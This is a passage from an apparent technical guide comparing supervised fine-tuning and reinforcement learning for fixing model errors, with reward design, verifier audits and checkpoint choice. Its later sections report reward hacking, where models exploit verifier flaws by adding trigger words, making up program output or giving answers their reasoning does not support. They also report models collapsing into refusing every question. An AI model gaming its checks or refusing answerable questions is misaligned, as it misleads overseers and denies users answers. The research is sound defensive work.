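Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in an earlier study, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems, look for errors and answer again, without telling it whether the first answer was right. They tried several kinds of SFT on the model's own attempts, and then an RL method called SCoRe. The percentages below show how many answers were correct on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

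| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| SFT on its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 |

The original model changed so many right answers to wrong ones that its second attempts were worse than its first. SFT on paired answers mainly taught it not to change its answers. During that training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first attempts, but worse at correcting its own new ones.

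Plain RL did not solve the problem either. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded a correct second attempt, the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. SCoRe prevents this in two stages. Stage one rewards the second attempt while a KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. Stage two rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts and α is a positive constant. This bonus raises the total reward when the model corrects a wrong answer and lowers it when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

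SCoRe's reported gains of 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval, a programming test, are changes in the difference between first- and second-attempt accuracy, rather than in final accuracy. On MATH, this difference went from −11.2 to +4.4 points. Ordinary RL on single answers reached 61.8% on the first attempt, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt. In this case, the model had to train on its own mistakes, but it also needed a reward that encouraged it to correct them.

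SFT can teach a model to recover from mistakes if its examples show how to do so efficiently. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, proved this for a simple model finding its way through a maze with W branches, each with K stages and L parallel routes per stage. After SFT on shortest paths alone, the model has not learned to back out of a wrong branch efficiently, and its search time grows in proportion to W × L^K. After RL with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length, search time grows in proportion to W × K. With three branches, three stages and five routes per stage, W × L^K is 375 and W × K is 9. SFT on the RL model's paths, including its retreats from dead ends, gives the same efficiency as RL. The proof covers a table of next-step probabilities, not a full language model, but it shows that RL's advantage in this setting comes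 from the paths used for training.

### How each method treats right and wrong answers

Suppose a model plays GeneralPoints with the hand A, 3, K, 6, and the prompt gives the king's value as 13. Two different equations are now correct: (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 and (13 − 6 + 1) × 3. The model usually writes the old equation, which counts the king as 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each equation as a single choice with its own score, which a softmax turns into a probability. One SFT step on an example answer y* changes the score of answer y in proportion to

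$$\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] - \pi(y)$$

where the first term is 1 for the example answer and 0 for any other. One RL step, averaged over many rollouts, changes it in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where r̄ is the average reward. With a reward of 1 for a correct equation and 0 for a wrong one, and with the first equation as the SFT example, the changes are as follows.

| Equation | Probability | Change from SFT | Change from RL |
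|---|---|---|---|
| (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 | 5% | +0.95 | +0.0425 |
| (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 | 10% | −0.10 | +0.0850 |
| (10 × 3 − 6) × 1 | 85% | −0.85 | −0.1275 |

SFT lowers the probability of the second equation, which is correct, because it is not the one in the example. It also lowers the probability of the wrong equation by a lot, but only because that probability was high to begin with. RL raises the probability of both correct equations and lowers that of the wrong one. Its changes are much smaller, which is one reason it tends to be slow when right answers are rare.

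With enough training, a model trained with SFT copies the frequencies in its data. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved this for a path-finding task in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. At the optimum, the model takes each next step as often as the training examples do in the same position, so a correct step that never appears there gets a probability of zero.

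Wang and colleagues also proved that the simplest form of RL, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, has the same loss as SFT on the correct answers the model has just sampled. Wrong answers do not appear in that loss, but they lose probability because the correct ones gain it. On average, this produces the same changes as the RL column above. So RL's advantage over SFT on a fixed dataset has to come from the sampling. As the model improves, it finds correct answers outside the original data and learns from them too.

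Penalizing wrong answers can make learning much faster. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. GRPO, which gives wrong answers a negative advantage, raised accuracy by 60.4 points. REINFORCE, an older method that they ran without an advantage estimate, raised it by 7.5 points.

The RL formula also gradually makes the model's correct solutions less varied, because the more probable of the two correct equations gains more. Wang and colleagues found that this loss of variety continues even after every training answer is correct. A KL penalty slows it but somewhat reduces accuracy.

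With that penalty, the best possible outcome of RL has an exact form, which Chen, Razin and colleagues use in their analysis:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)}{Z(x)}$$

Here π₀ is the model before RL and β is the weight of the KL penalty. RL multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The factors are then e², or 7.39, and 1. If correct answers start at 5%, they end at (0.05 × 7.39)/(0.05 × 7.39 + 0.95), or 28%. If they start at one in a million, they end at about seven in a million.

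Developers often use much weaker penalties. With the weight of 0.04 that DeepSeek used for GRPO, the same formula gives a factor of e²⁵, about 72 billion, which would make even the one-in-a-million answer almost certain at the optimum. But RL can only reach that optimum by sampling the answer, and 64 rollouts would include it about 0.006% of the time. SFT avoids this problem because an example raises an answer's score most strongly when the model gives that answer the lowest probability.

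### Effects on other abilities

Training that removes one error can damage unrelated abilities. Chen, Razin and colleagues measured this by training models on one task and testing them on several others, including mathematics and the handling of unsafe requests. The SFT examples were correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

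| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
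| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved instruction following more, but it caused larger losses on other tasks in every row. Some of that loss depends on the training settings. When Chen, Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for SFT on the original model's own correct answers, the losses shrank, but the model became less accurate on the trained task. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off for SFT of Qwen2.5-VL on image classification, and it found that GRPO caused little forgetting throughout.

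Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation based on KL divergence. Many models could solve a new task perfectly, and RL tends to find one close to the original model. In the card example, the closest distribution that is always correct keeps the two correct equations in their original ratio, at 33% and 67%. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.15), or 1.90. SFT on the first equation alone pushes that equation's probability towards 100%. At 100%, the model would also be perfect on this hand, but its divergence would be ln(1/0.05), or 3.00, a larger change than the task requires.

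To test whether the distance matters, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. They then measured how much it forgot about classifying clothes. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. In language models, the figure was 71%. (They measured the divergence by averaging over the original model's answers, the reverse of the direction used in the calculation above, though in the digit experiment both directions predicted forgetting well.)

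In their most informative test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels in the digit task would change the network least, then used those labels for "oracle" SFT. This caused less forgetting than RL did. On a science task, methods that used the model's own current answers caused less forgetting than those that didn't, whether or not training included wrong answers. This result is strong evidence against the idea that RL preserves abilities because it learns from failures.

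The role of KL divergence is less settled. Chen, Razin and colleagues agree that the source of the answers is what matters, but in their experiments, divergence from the original model did not always predict forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except for Llama on instruction following.

One of their results seems to conflict with the simple theory. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, the closest to the original model is the model's own correct answers in their original proportions, so SFT on a sample of them should cause very little forgetting. In practice it caused severe forgetting. The theory may still be right, because a finite sample is not the whole distribution and the default learning rate was high. But when Chen, Razin and colleagues sampled new answers at the start of every pass through the data, SFT matched the accuracy of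 ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This worked nearly as well as sampling new answers at every step.

Similar evidence exists for images. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Learning Novel Tasks Stably*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to put the nine pieces of a scrambled picture in order. The original model solved none of the 100 test puzzles. SFT on the correct orders reached 62% in 2,738 steps, and GRPO reached 66% in 27,360. With only 100 puzzles, a four-point difference is too small to show that GRPO is more accurate, but GRPO took ten times as many steps, each of which also required sampling. GRPO could learn the task even though the original model solved no puzzles, because it gave partial credit for each piece in the right place.

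The model's accuracy at locating described objects in images fell by 10 to 13 points after SFT, but by less than two after GRPO. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the SFT model often answered these questions with a list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of a box around the object. Some of the apparent forgetting therefore came from using the puzzles' answer format in another task.

They then collected correct answers from the GRPO model and used them for SFT on the original model. The resulting model reached 66% on the puzzles in 10,674 steps, and its object-location scores fell by at most 1.3 points. This again suggests that the data matter more than the algorithm. However, the collected answers included written reasoning, while the first SFT dataset contained only lists of numbers, so the two datasets differed in format as well as source. This method also required running GRPO first.

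### Which weights change

SFT also changed more of a model's weights than RL did when Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared public checkpoints before and after each kind of training. SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, and RL left between 36% and 92%. Many of those checkpoints differ in training data and length of training. A fairer comparison uses SFT and RL versions of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, that perform about equally well in mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of that model's stored weights unchanged, and RL left 68.3%.

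Rounding is much of the reason RL appears to change only a small part of the network. The models store weights in bfloat16, a format with roughly three significant digits, so a very small change can disappear. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the previously unchanged weights changed. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their RL training in a more precise format and got the same performance, but almost all the weights changed.

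RL and SFT still differ in which weights they change. Zhu and colleagues simplified each weight matrix by keeping only its strongest directions, and called the largest weights in the result "principal". RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, while SFT's changes tended to fall on them. RL also rotated the strongest directions less than SFT did. In one layer, five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed sets of weights that overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. This overlap is moderate, but in another model, the overlap between runs fell to chance level in selected layers after Zhu and colleagues scrambled those layers' structure without changing the model's outputs. The starting model therefore seems to influence which weights RL changes.

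Which weights RL changes matters for anyone who trains only some of them to save memory. RL restricted to the principal half of the weights learned worst, while RL on a selection of about 70%, favouring small and non-principal weights, came close to RL on all the weights. The weight changes are a weaker explanation of why RL preserves other abilities. In the digit experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than the change in the network's answers did.

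### Filtering by difficulty

RL with GRPO may also generalize better than SFT because it learns only from questions of medium difficulty. GRPO gets no signal when all sampled answers to a question earn the same reward, as tends to happen when the question is very easy or very hard, while SFT learns from every question. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that this unintended filtering explains much of RL's advantage on out-of-distribution tests.

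One study sampled eight answers to each training question from Qwen2.5-VL and called a question easy if all were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. It then ran supervised fine-tuning separately on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on hard questions raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object. Training on medium questions raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 points on the artistic pictures.

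Next, they compared SFT on filtered data with SFT and GRPO on all the data. The table gives the average accuracy on four out-of-distribution tests, two of classifying images and two of locating objects.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 61.1 |

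The paper gives the last figure as 62.1, but the four scores behind it average 61.1. Filtered SFT still beat GRPO and was 3.2 to 4.9 times faster, including the time for filtering. However, GRPO was better on one of the object-location tests for both models. When Lu and colleagues trained all the weights of the smaller model instead of a small set of added weights, GRPO also did better on artistic pictures, scoring 50.6% compared with 45.0% for filtered SFT.

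The result seriously challenges the idea that RL has a special ability to generalize. It is less clear whether it also counts against the explanation based on the model's own answers. In image classification, the correct answer is a single word, and for an easy or medium question the model has already produced that word at least once in eight attempts. Filtering therefore leaves only examples whose answers the model could have written itself, so the two explanations lead to almost the same prediction.

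Lu and colleagues partly separated the effect of filtering from the effect of outside answers in a reasoning test where a larger model supplied the SFT answers. The 7B model averaged 55.3% after SFT on medium examples, 53.9% after unfiltered SFT, 53.1% after GRPO and 53.2% after SFT on its own correct answers. Filtering added 1.4 points even with the larger model's answers. The remaining 0.8 points of the lead over GRPO may simply reflect the quality of those answers.

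Filtering has the same drawback for correcting learned errors as dropping unanimous prompts in RL. Both discard the questions that the model always gets wrong, which may be the ones that most need fixing. SFT on the remaining examples may generalize well partly because it doesn't try to correct those errors.

### When to use each method

These experiments give developers a reasonable basis for choosing between SFT and RL, but most taught a model a new task instead of trying to remove one identified error, and few gave SFT as many sampled answers as RL.

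SFT is the better choice, at least as a first step, when the model never produces the right answer in several hundred attempts. It is also the practical choice when no program can judge the answers. The same is true when the correction is a single fact or a fixed format, so there is little to gain from exploring alternatives. A low learning rate, or a KL penalty like the one Kaplan and colleagues used, can limit the damage SFT does to the model's other knowledge.

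RL is better when the model is sometimes right, a reliable verifier exists, and a question has many acceptable answers. It is particularly suitable for errors that arise midway through the model's own reasoning, which supplied examples represent poorly. It is also safer when the model has many other abilities to preserve, provided the developer has enough compute for the sampling.

If a verifier exists but RL is too expensive, the best thing to try first is probably SFT on the model's own verified answers, with new answers sampled at each pass. Becker and colleagues found that without verification, a model's own answers can be worse training data than answers from outside sources.

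## Building a task whose reward exposes the error

RL can only correct an error that lowers the model's reward. In GeneralPoints, a model that always counts a king as 10 loses no reward as long as kings are worth 10. A developer using RL therefore needs a task on which the error and the right behaviour earn different rewards.

### State the error as a prediction

The developer first writes down which inputs the faulty model will get wrong and what it will answer. For example, "Shown an animal with an unusual number of legs, the model will give the usual number" specifies both, while "The model is bad at counting legs" is too vague to test. A specific prediction also separates the suspected error from others. A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog is probably relying on its prior that dogs have four legs, while one that answers "six" has probably miscounted. If most of the wrong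 answers are sixes, a task designed to counter the prior would miss the real error.

### Find inputs that separate the error from the right answer

The developer needs counterfactual images of dogs, because in ordinary photographs counting the legs and assuming the usual number both give "four". The developer also has to choose the leg counts carefully.

Suppose every training image shows five legs. A model that counts them correctly nine times in ten earns an average reward of 0.9, while a model that answers "five" regardless of the image earns 1. RL would therefore favour replacing one fixed answer with another. Now suppose that equal numbers of images show three, four, five and six legs. Always giving any one of these answers earns an average of 0.25, and so does any random mixture of them. The model has to use the image to earn more.

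However, a model can use the image without counting legs. If all the dogs have five legs and all the horses have three, it can earn full reward by recognising the species. If only the four-legged animals are unedited, it can use traces of editing to infer the answer. Each species should therefore appear with every leg count, and the four-legged images should go through the same editing software. Similarly, if the error is a text habit such as following hints planted in the prompt, the hints have to be wrong often enough that following them is a poor way to earn reward.

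Some abilities have no short answer that a simple program can check. A 200-word description of a photograph, for example, can be wrong in dozens of places. In *ViCrit*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted one false detail in an accurate description and trained the model to find it. They started with about 384,000 images with human-written captions averaging 196 words. GPT-4 replaced one phrase in each caption with something false but plausible and visually similar, such as another object, colour, number or position. This produced 875,000 altered captions.

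The model sees the image and the altered caption, and has to copy out the false phrase. A program gives a reward of 0.9 if the answer matches that phrase, plus 0.1 for the right output format. Blind guessing rarely succeeds because the caption contains many phrases. The program also accepts extra words around the phrase if the model copied them exactly from the caption. Taken literally, that rule would reward copying out the whole caption, so anyone reusing it should limit answer length.

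Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on this task with GRPO, and both improved on all eight general tests.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 67.8 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| MathVision (competition mathematics with images) | 23.6 | 25.7 | 35.2 | 40.1 |
| MathVerse (mathematical diagrams) | 44.5 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 59.8 |
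| MMMU (university-level questions) | 50.6 | 52.0 | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| MMStar (general questions about images) | 61.7 | 61.9 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| MM-Vet (mixed skills) | 66.0 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| VLMs Are Blind (simple visual tasks) | 49.3 | 52.6 | 61.3 | 65.8 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 41.4 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Average | 50.6 | 53.0 | 59.8 | 63.2 |

The models also invented fewer objects in their own image descriptions. The share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the image fell from 28.0% to 25.2% for the smaller model and from 26.4% to 21.0% for the larger one. These comparisons are with the models before training, so they don't separate the effect of this task from that of RL on images in general.

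The results on the trained skill are more mixed. On a test of 607 images with hand-checked planted errors, the 7B model improved from 21.9% to 35.6%, but the 72B model only from 42.4% to 43.0%. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the models may have seen some of them before. Both models got much better at finding false counts but worse at finding false positions and false text. On text, the 72B model fell from 54.4% to 25.3%. Wang and colleagues blame an imbalance in the training data. If they are right, a developer should set the proportion of each kind of planted error rather than leave it to the model that writes the errors.

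### Write the verifier

A verifier for leg counting only has to compare two numbers, as long as it treats "5", "five" and "five legs" as the same answer. But a blind guess earns the reward a quarter of the time.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) dealt with a worse version of this problem in *OmniVerifier-M1*. They were training models to judge whether an image matches a description, and guessing "true" or "false" is often right. So they also had the model draw a box around the mistake, which a program scored by dividing the area shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. For comparison, they asked for a written explanation instead and had a second model grade it. On a test of visual judgement, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 65.4% to 67.1% when trained with boxes and to 67.0% when trained with explanations. Computing the reward took about 0.02 milliseconds per answer for a box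 and 20 milliseconds for an explanation. In leg counting, the equivalent would be to have the model mark each leg.

### Decide on partial credit

When right answers are rare, partial credit gives RL a usable training signal. In the scrambled-picture puzzles described earlier, for instance, the model learned from credit for each correctly placed piece before it could solve a whole puzzle.

Partial credit can also reward the error. Suppose an answer that is off by one leg gets half the reward. On animals with three, four, five and six legs, always answering "four" then scores 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.5, twice the average without partial credit. Credit for each correctly marked leg has the same weakness, since a model that marks four legs of a five-legged dog gets most of the reward. Partial credit is safer when it goes to something the faulty behaviour never produces, such as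 a mark on the added leg.

### Decide what "I don't know" earns

For false facts, the developer also has to decide how to score a refusal to answer. Suppose a model can correctly answer 40 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it always answers, it gets about 46 right and 54 wrong. If it says "I don't know" to the other 60, it gets 40 right and none wrong. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing scores about 46 and saying "I don't know" scores 40. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, guessing scores about −8 and saying "I don't know" still scores 40.

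In general, suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability p of being right should answer only if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 4 sets it at 80%.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the version with a penalty of 1, using GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The table compares this version with a reward that treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and with two kinds of SFT.

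| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| SFT on correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for questions the model never got right | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| RL, "I don't know" counts as wrong | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| RL, "I don't know" earns 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Compared with the accuracy-only reward, the neutral score for "I don't know" halved the number of wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points. Without retrieved documents, the share of right answers across four benchmarks fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, while the share of wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. In that setting, the model learned when to stop guessing but did not learn new facts. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.5, the model gave that answer to 33.7% of the CRAG questions. With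 a reward of −0.5, it did so for 15.4%.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also scored the reasoning. A right answer earned 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, so refusing had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was below two-thirds. A correct output format added 1 point and an incorrect one subtracted 1. GPT-4o-mini then split the reasoning into factual claims and checked them against a knowledge base, and the fraction it could support, from 0 to 1, was added to the reward.

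They applied this to a 7B model that had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model got five questions (1.7%) right both before and after, so the whole drop in wrong answers came from refusing more often.

The check on the reasoning seems to have contributed little. Without it, the model still cut its wrong answers to 60.7%, and on a Chinese version of the test its error rate was 41.0%, compared with 58.3% with the check. The score for refusals mattered far more. When Ren and colleagues scored refusals −1, the same as wrong answers, refusals rose early in training and then fell back, and wrong answers ended at 78.7%.

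Rewarding "I don't know" can also make a model abstain too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward on multiple-choice medical questions. At −0.5, Granite-3.3-2B almost never answered "I don't know", and at 0.3 it always did. On open-ended questions the reward had little effect, because the model answered "I don't know" too rarely for RL to reinforce it. *KARL* (2026) reports that even the +1/0/−1 reward can drive a model to refuse every question. Every rollout then gets the same reward, so learning stops.

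GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose one of eight rollouts is right, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". The mean reward is −0.5, and the advantages are +2.12 for the right answer, −0.71 for each wrong one and +0.71 for each "I don't know". Training therefore reinforces refusal on a question the model can sometimes answer. It makes refusal less likely only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

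*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such a drift spreads. A model's tendency to answer is partly shared between questions, so negative rewards on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. As answers become rare, the reward signal fades, and in the paper's theoretical model the pull of the KL penalty fades at the same rate. During this process the average reward climbs from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress. In the experiments, within ten training steps, a 1.5B model stopped answering questions it could still solve.

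Their remedy is to make the model answer every time and state a confidence c between 0 and 1. Training rewards correctness and adds a second term, 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 30% of the time earns an average of 0.79 from the second term by stating 0.3, and 0.43 by stating 0.9. When people use the model, the developer hides answers below a chosen confidence. In their tests, this raised accuracy and the number of questions answered, but on far fewer models than the simpler reward.

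### Mix in ordinary cases

A model trained only on unanswerable questions could earn full reward by always saying "I don't know", just as a model trained only on five-legged animals could always say "five". Including ordinary cases in the training set guards against this. In the analysis by Che and colleagues, one necessary condition for a collapse into refusal is that answering everything would lose points on average. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, this condition isn't met if the model is right on more than half of the training set.

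Under GRPO, ordinary cases can protect correct answers without otherwise affecting the repair. If every rollout on an unedited photo of a dog correctly answers "four", the advantages are all zero and the photo has no effect. If the repair starts to spoil those answers, some rollouts fail, and training on the photo favors the correct answer again.

However, too many ordinary images will hide the error. If half the images show ordinary four-legged animals and the other half are counterfactual images that show three, four, five or six legs equally often, a model that always answers "four" earns an average reward of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.625. The developer should therefore record the reward on counterfactual and ordinary images separately.

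### Audit the verifier

A verifier can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that which kind is more common depends largely on what the verifier checks. Programs that compare answers with a known solution mostly produce false negatives. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the known solution but written differently. Software tests tend to produce false positives. In another study, 28.5% of sampled programming tasks had a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong. Language models used as judges also tend to produce false positives, and some approve answers that consist of a single punctuation mark.

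The effect on training depends on whether the model can learn to trigger the verifier's errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by adding known faults to a perfect verifier. The task was to solve addition and subtraction problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They measured accuracy on 500 new questions after up to 500 steps of RL with four rollouts per question.

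| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Olmo 3 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
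| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

**Random errors** mostly slowed learning, because a model cannot learn to cause them and right answers still receive a higher reward on average than wrong ones. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, the average gap in reward is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, half the gap with a perfect verifier. Egashira and colleagues say final performance was largely unaffected, but Olmo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its right answers.

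**Consistent false negatives** also delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and Olmo inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then kept learning arithmetic.

That result depends on the model being unable to abstain. Under the +1/0/−1 reward, a model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.2 per answer. If the verifier rejects a fifth of its right answers, only 48% pass, the average falls to −0.04, and "I don't know", which scores 0, becomes the better choice. This may be what happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their model judge with a simple rule-based verifier. The trained model answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and essentially none correctly, and refused the rest.

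Consistent false positives did the most damage. When the verifier accepted wrong answers within a fixed margin, nearly every rollout passed by about step 50, so there was little left to learn from. The two trigger words had very different effects because models rewarded for "Certainly" just put the word in front of their normal working, while those rewarded for "python" wrote a program and then made up its output.

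To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues trained Olmo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They had already measured how often each phrase appeared in the untrained model's answers and whether those answers were better or worse than average. Common phrases from poor answers led to collapse. Phrases from good answers led to a plateau, and rarer phrases from poor answers tended to disappear without doing harm. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both, although it let through fewer wrong answers at the start.

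Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten prevented most of the damage from a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. The models still usually produced the trigger.

An audit should therefore look at what the verifier's mistakes have in common as well as how many there are. The developer can sample several hundred answers from the starting checkpoint, check by hand whether the verifier was right to accept or reject each one, and repeat this during training as the answers change. It also helps to test the verifier with a blank answer, a fixed answer, the original error and correct answers in unusual formats. In the leg-counting task, the answer key needs checking too. An image editor asked for a fifth leg may fail to add one, and a key based on the request would then penalise the model for counting correctly. A model that learns to exploit mistakes in the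 verifier or the key is reward hacking, which can make the original error worse.

### Check whether the reasoning supports the answer

Even a perfect verifier of final answers will reward a right answer that does not follow from the reasoning. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) give the example of a model that works out X = −11 and then answers 10, which is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on image questions, rewarding only the final answer, and had another model judge whether the reasoning supported that answer.

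Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both right and consistent with the reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from right answers that the model's own reasoning did not support. The share of all answers that were inconsistent with the reasoning rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

Jia and colleagues tried three additions to the reward. The first was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. The second was a language model that gave each rollout's reasoning its own score from 0 to 1. In the third, the same language model ranked all the correct rollouts for a question, so that better reasoning got a higher reward but every correct answer still scored above every wrong one. For example, if the model ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last, their rewards become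 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while wrong answers stay at 0.

| Reward | Right (%) | Right and consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| With a process reward model | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| With separate scores | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| With ranking | 55.9 | 54.7 |

The process reward model limited the growth in inconsistency but lost nearly all the gain in accuracy. Ranking did best, probably in part because comparisons are more stable than separate scores. When Jia and colleagues repeated the judging on the same answers, the rewards from ranking varied 38% less.

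However, the judge saw only the text, not the images. It could catch a model that counts four legs and answers "five", but not one that reports five legs without using the image. For perception errors, having the model box or mark each leg is a better check, because a program can compare the boxes or marks with the image's known contents.

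## Choosing the checkpoint from which to start reinforcement learning

RL can't improve a model that never earns the reward, even if the task is well designed. A developer usually has a base model and a series of SFT checkpoints to choose from. Several experiments suggest that it is often a mistake to start from the last checkpoint or the one with the best score, though these are the natural choices. The model needs enough SFT to produce right answers that RL can reinforce, but too much SFT can make it hard for RL to improve the model further.

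### RL from early and late checkpoints

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* provides the most detailed evidence. Jin, Luan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on GeneralPoints under the ordinary rule, which counts every face card as 10. They then ran RL under the same rule, starting separately from many of the checkpoints, and tested each model before and after RL on 234 hands under the changed rule.

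Llama had learned the answer format by about checkpoint 50, and its accuracy on the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140. After that, that accuracy fell while the loss on new hands under the ordinary rule was still decreasing, so a standard check for overfitting would not have detected a problem.

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an earlier version of the work, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) report that Llama's accuracy on the changed rule peaked at 17.5% during SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT and rose to 15.4% after RL. With 234 hands, that is 41, 21 and 36 correct answers, so RL recovered 15 of the 20 lost. Qwen went from 46 correct answers to 40 and back to 46, a change small enough to be chance.

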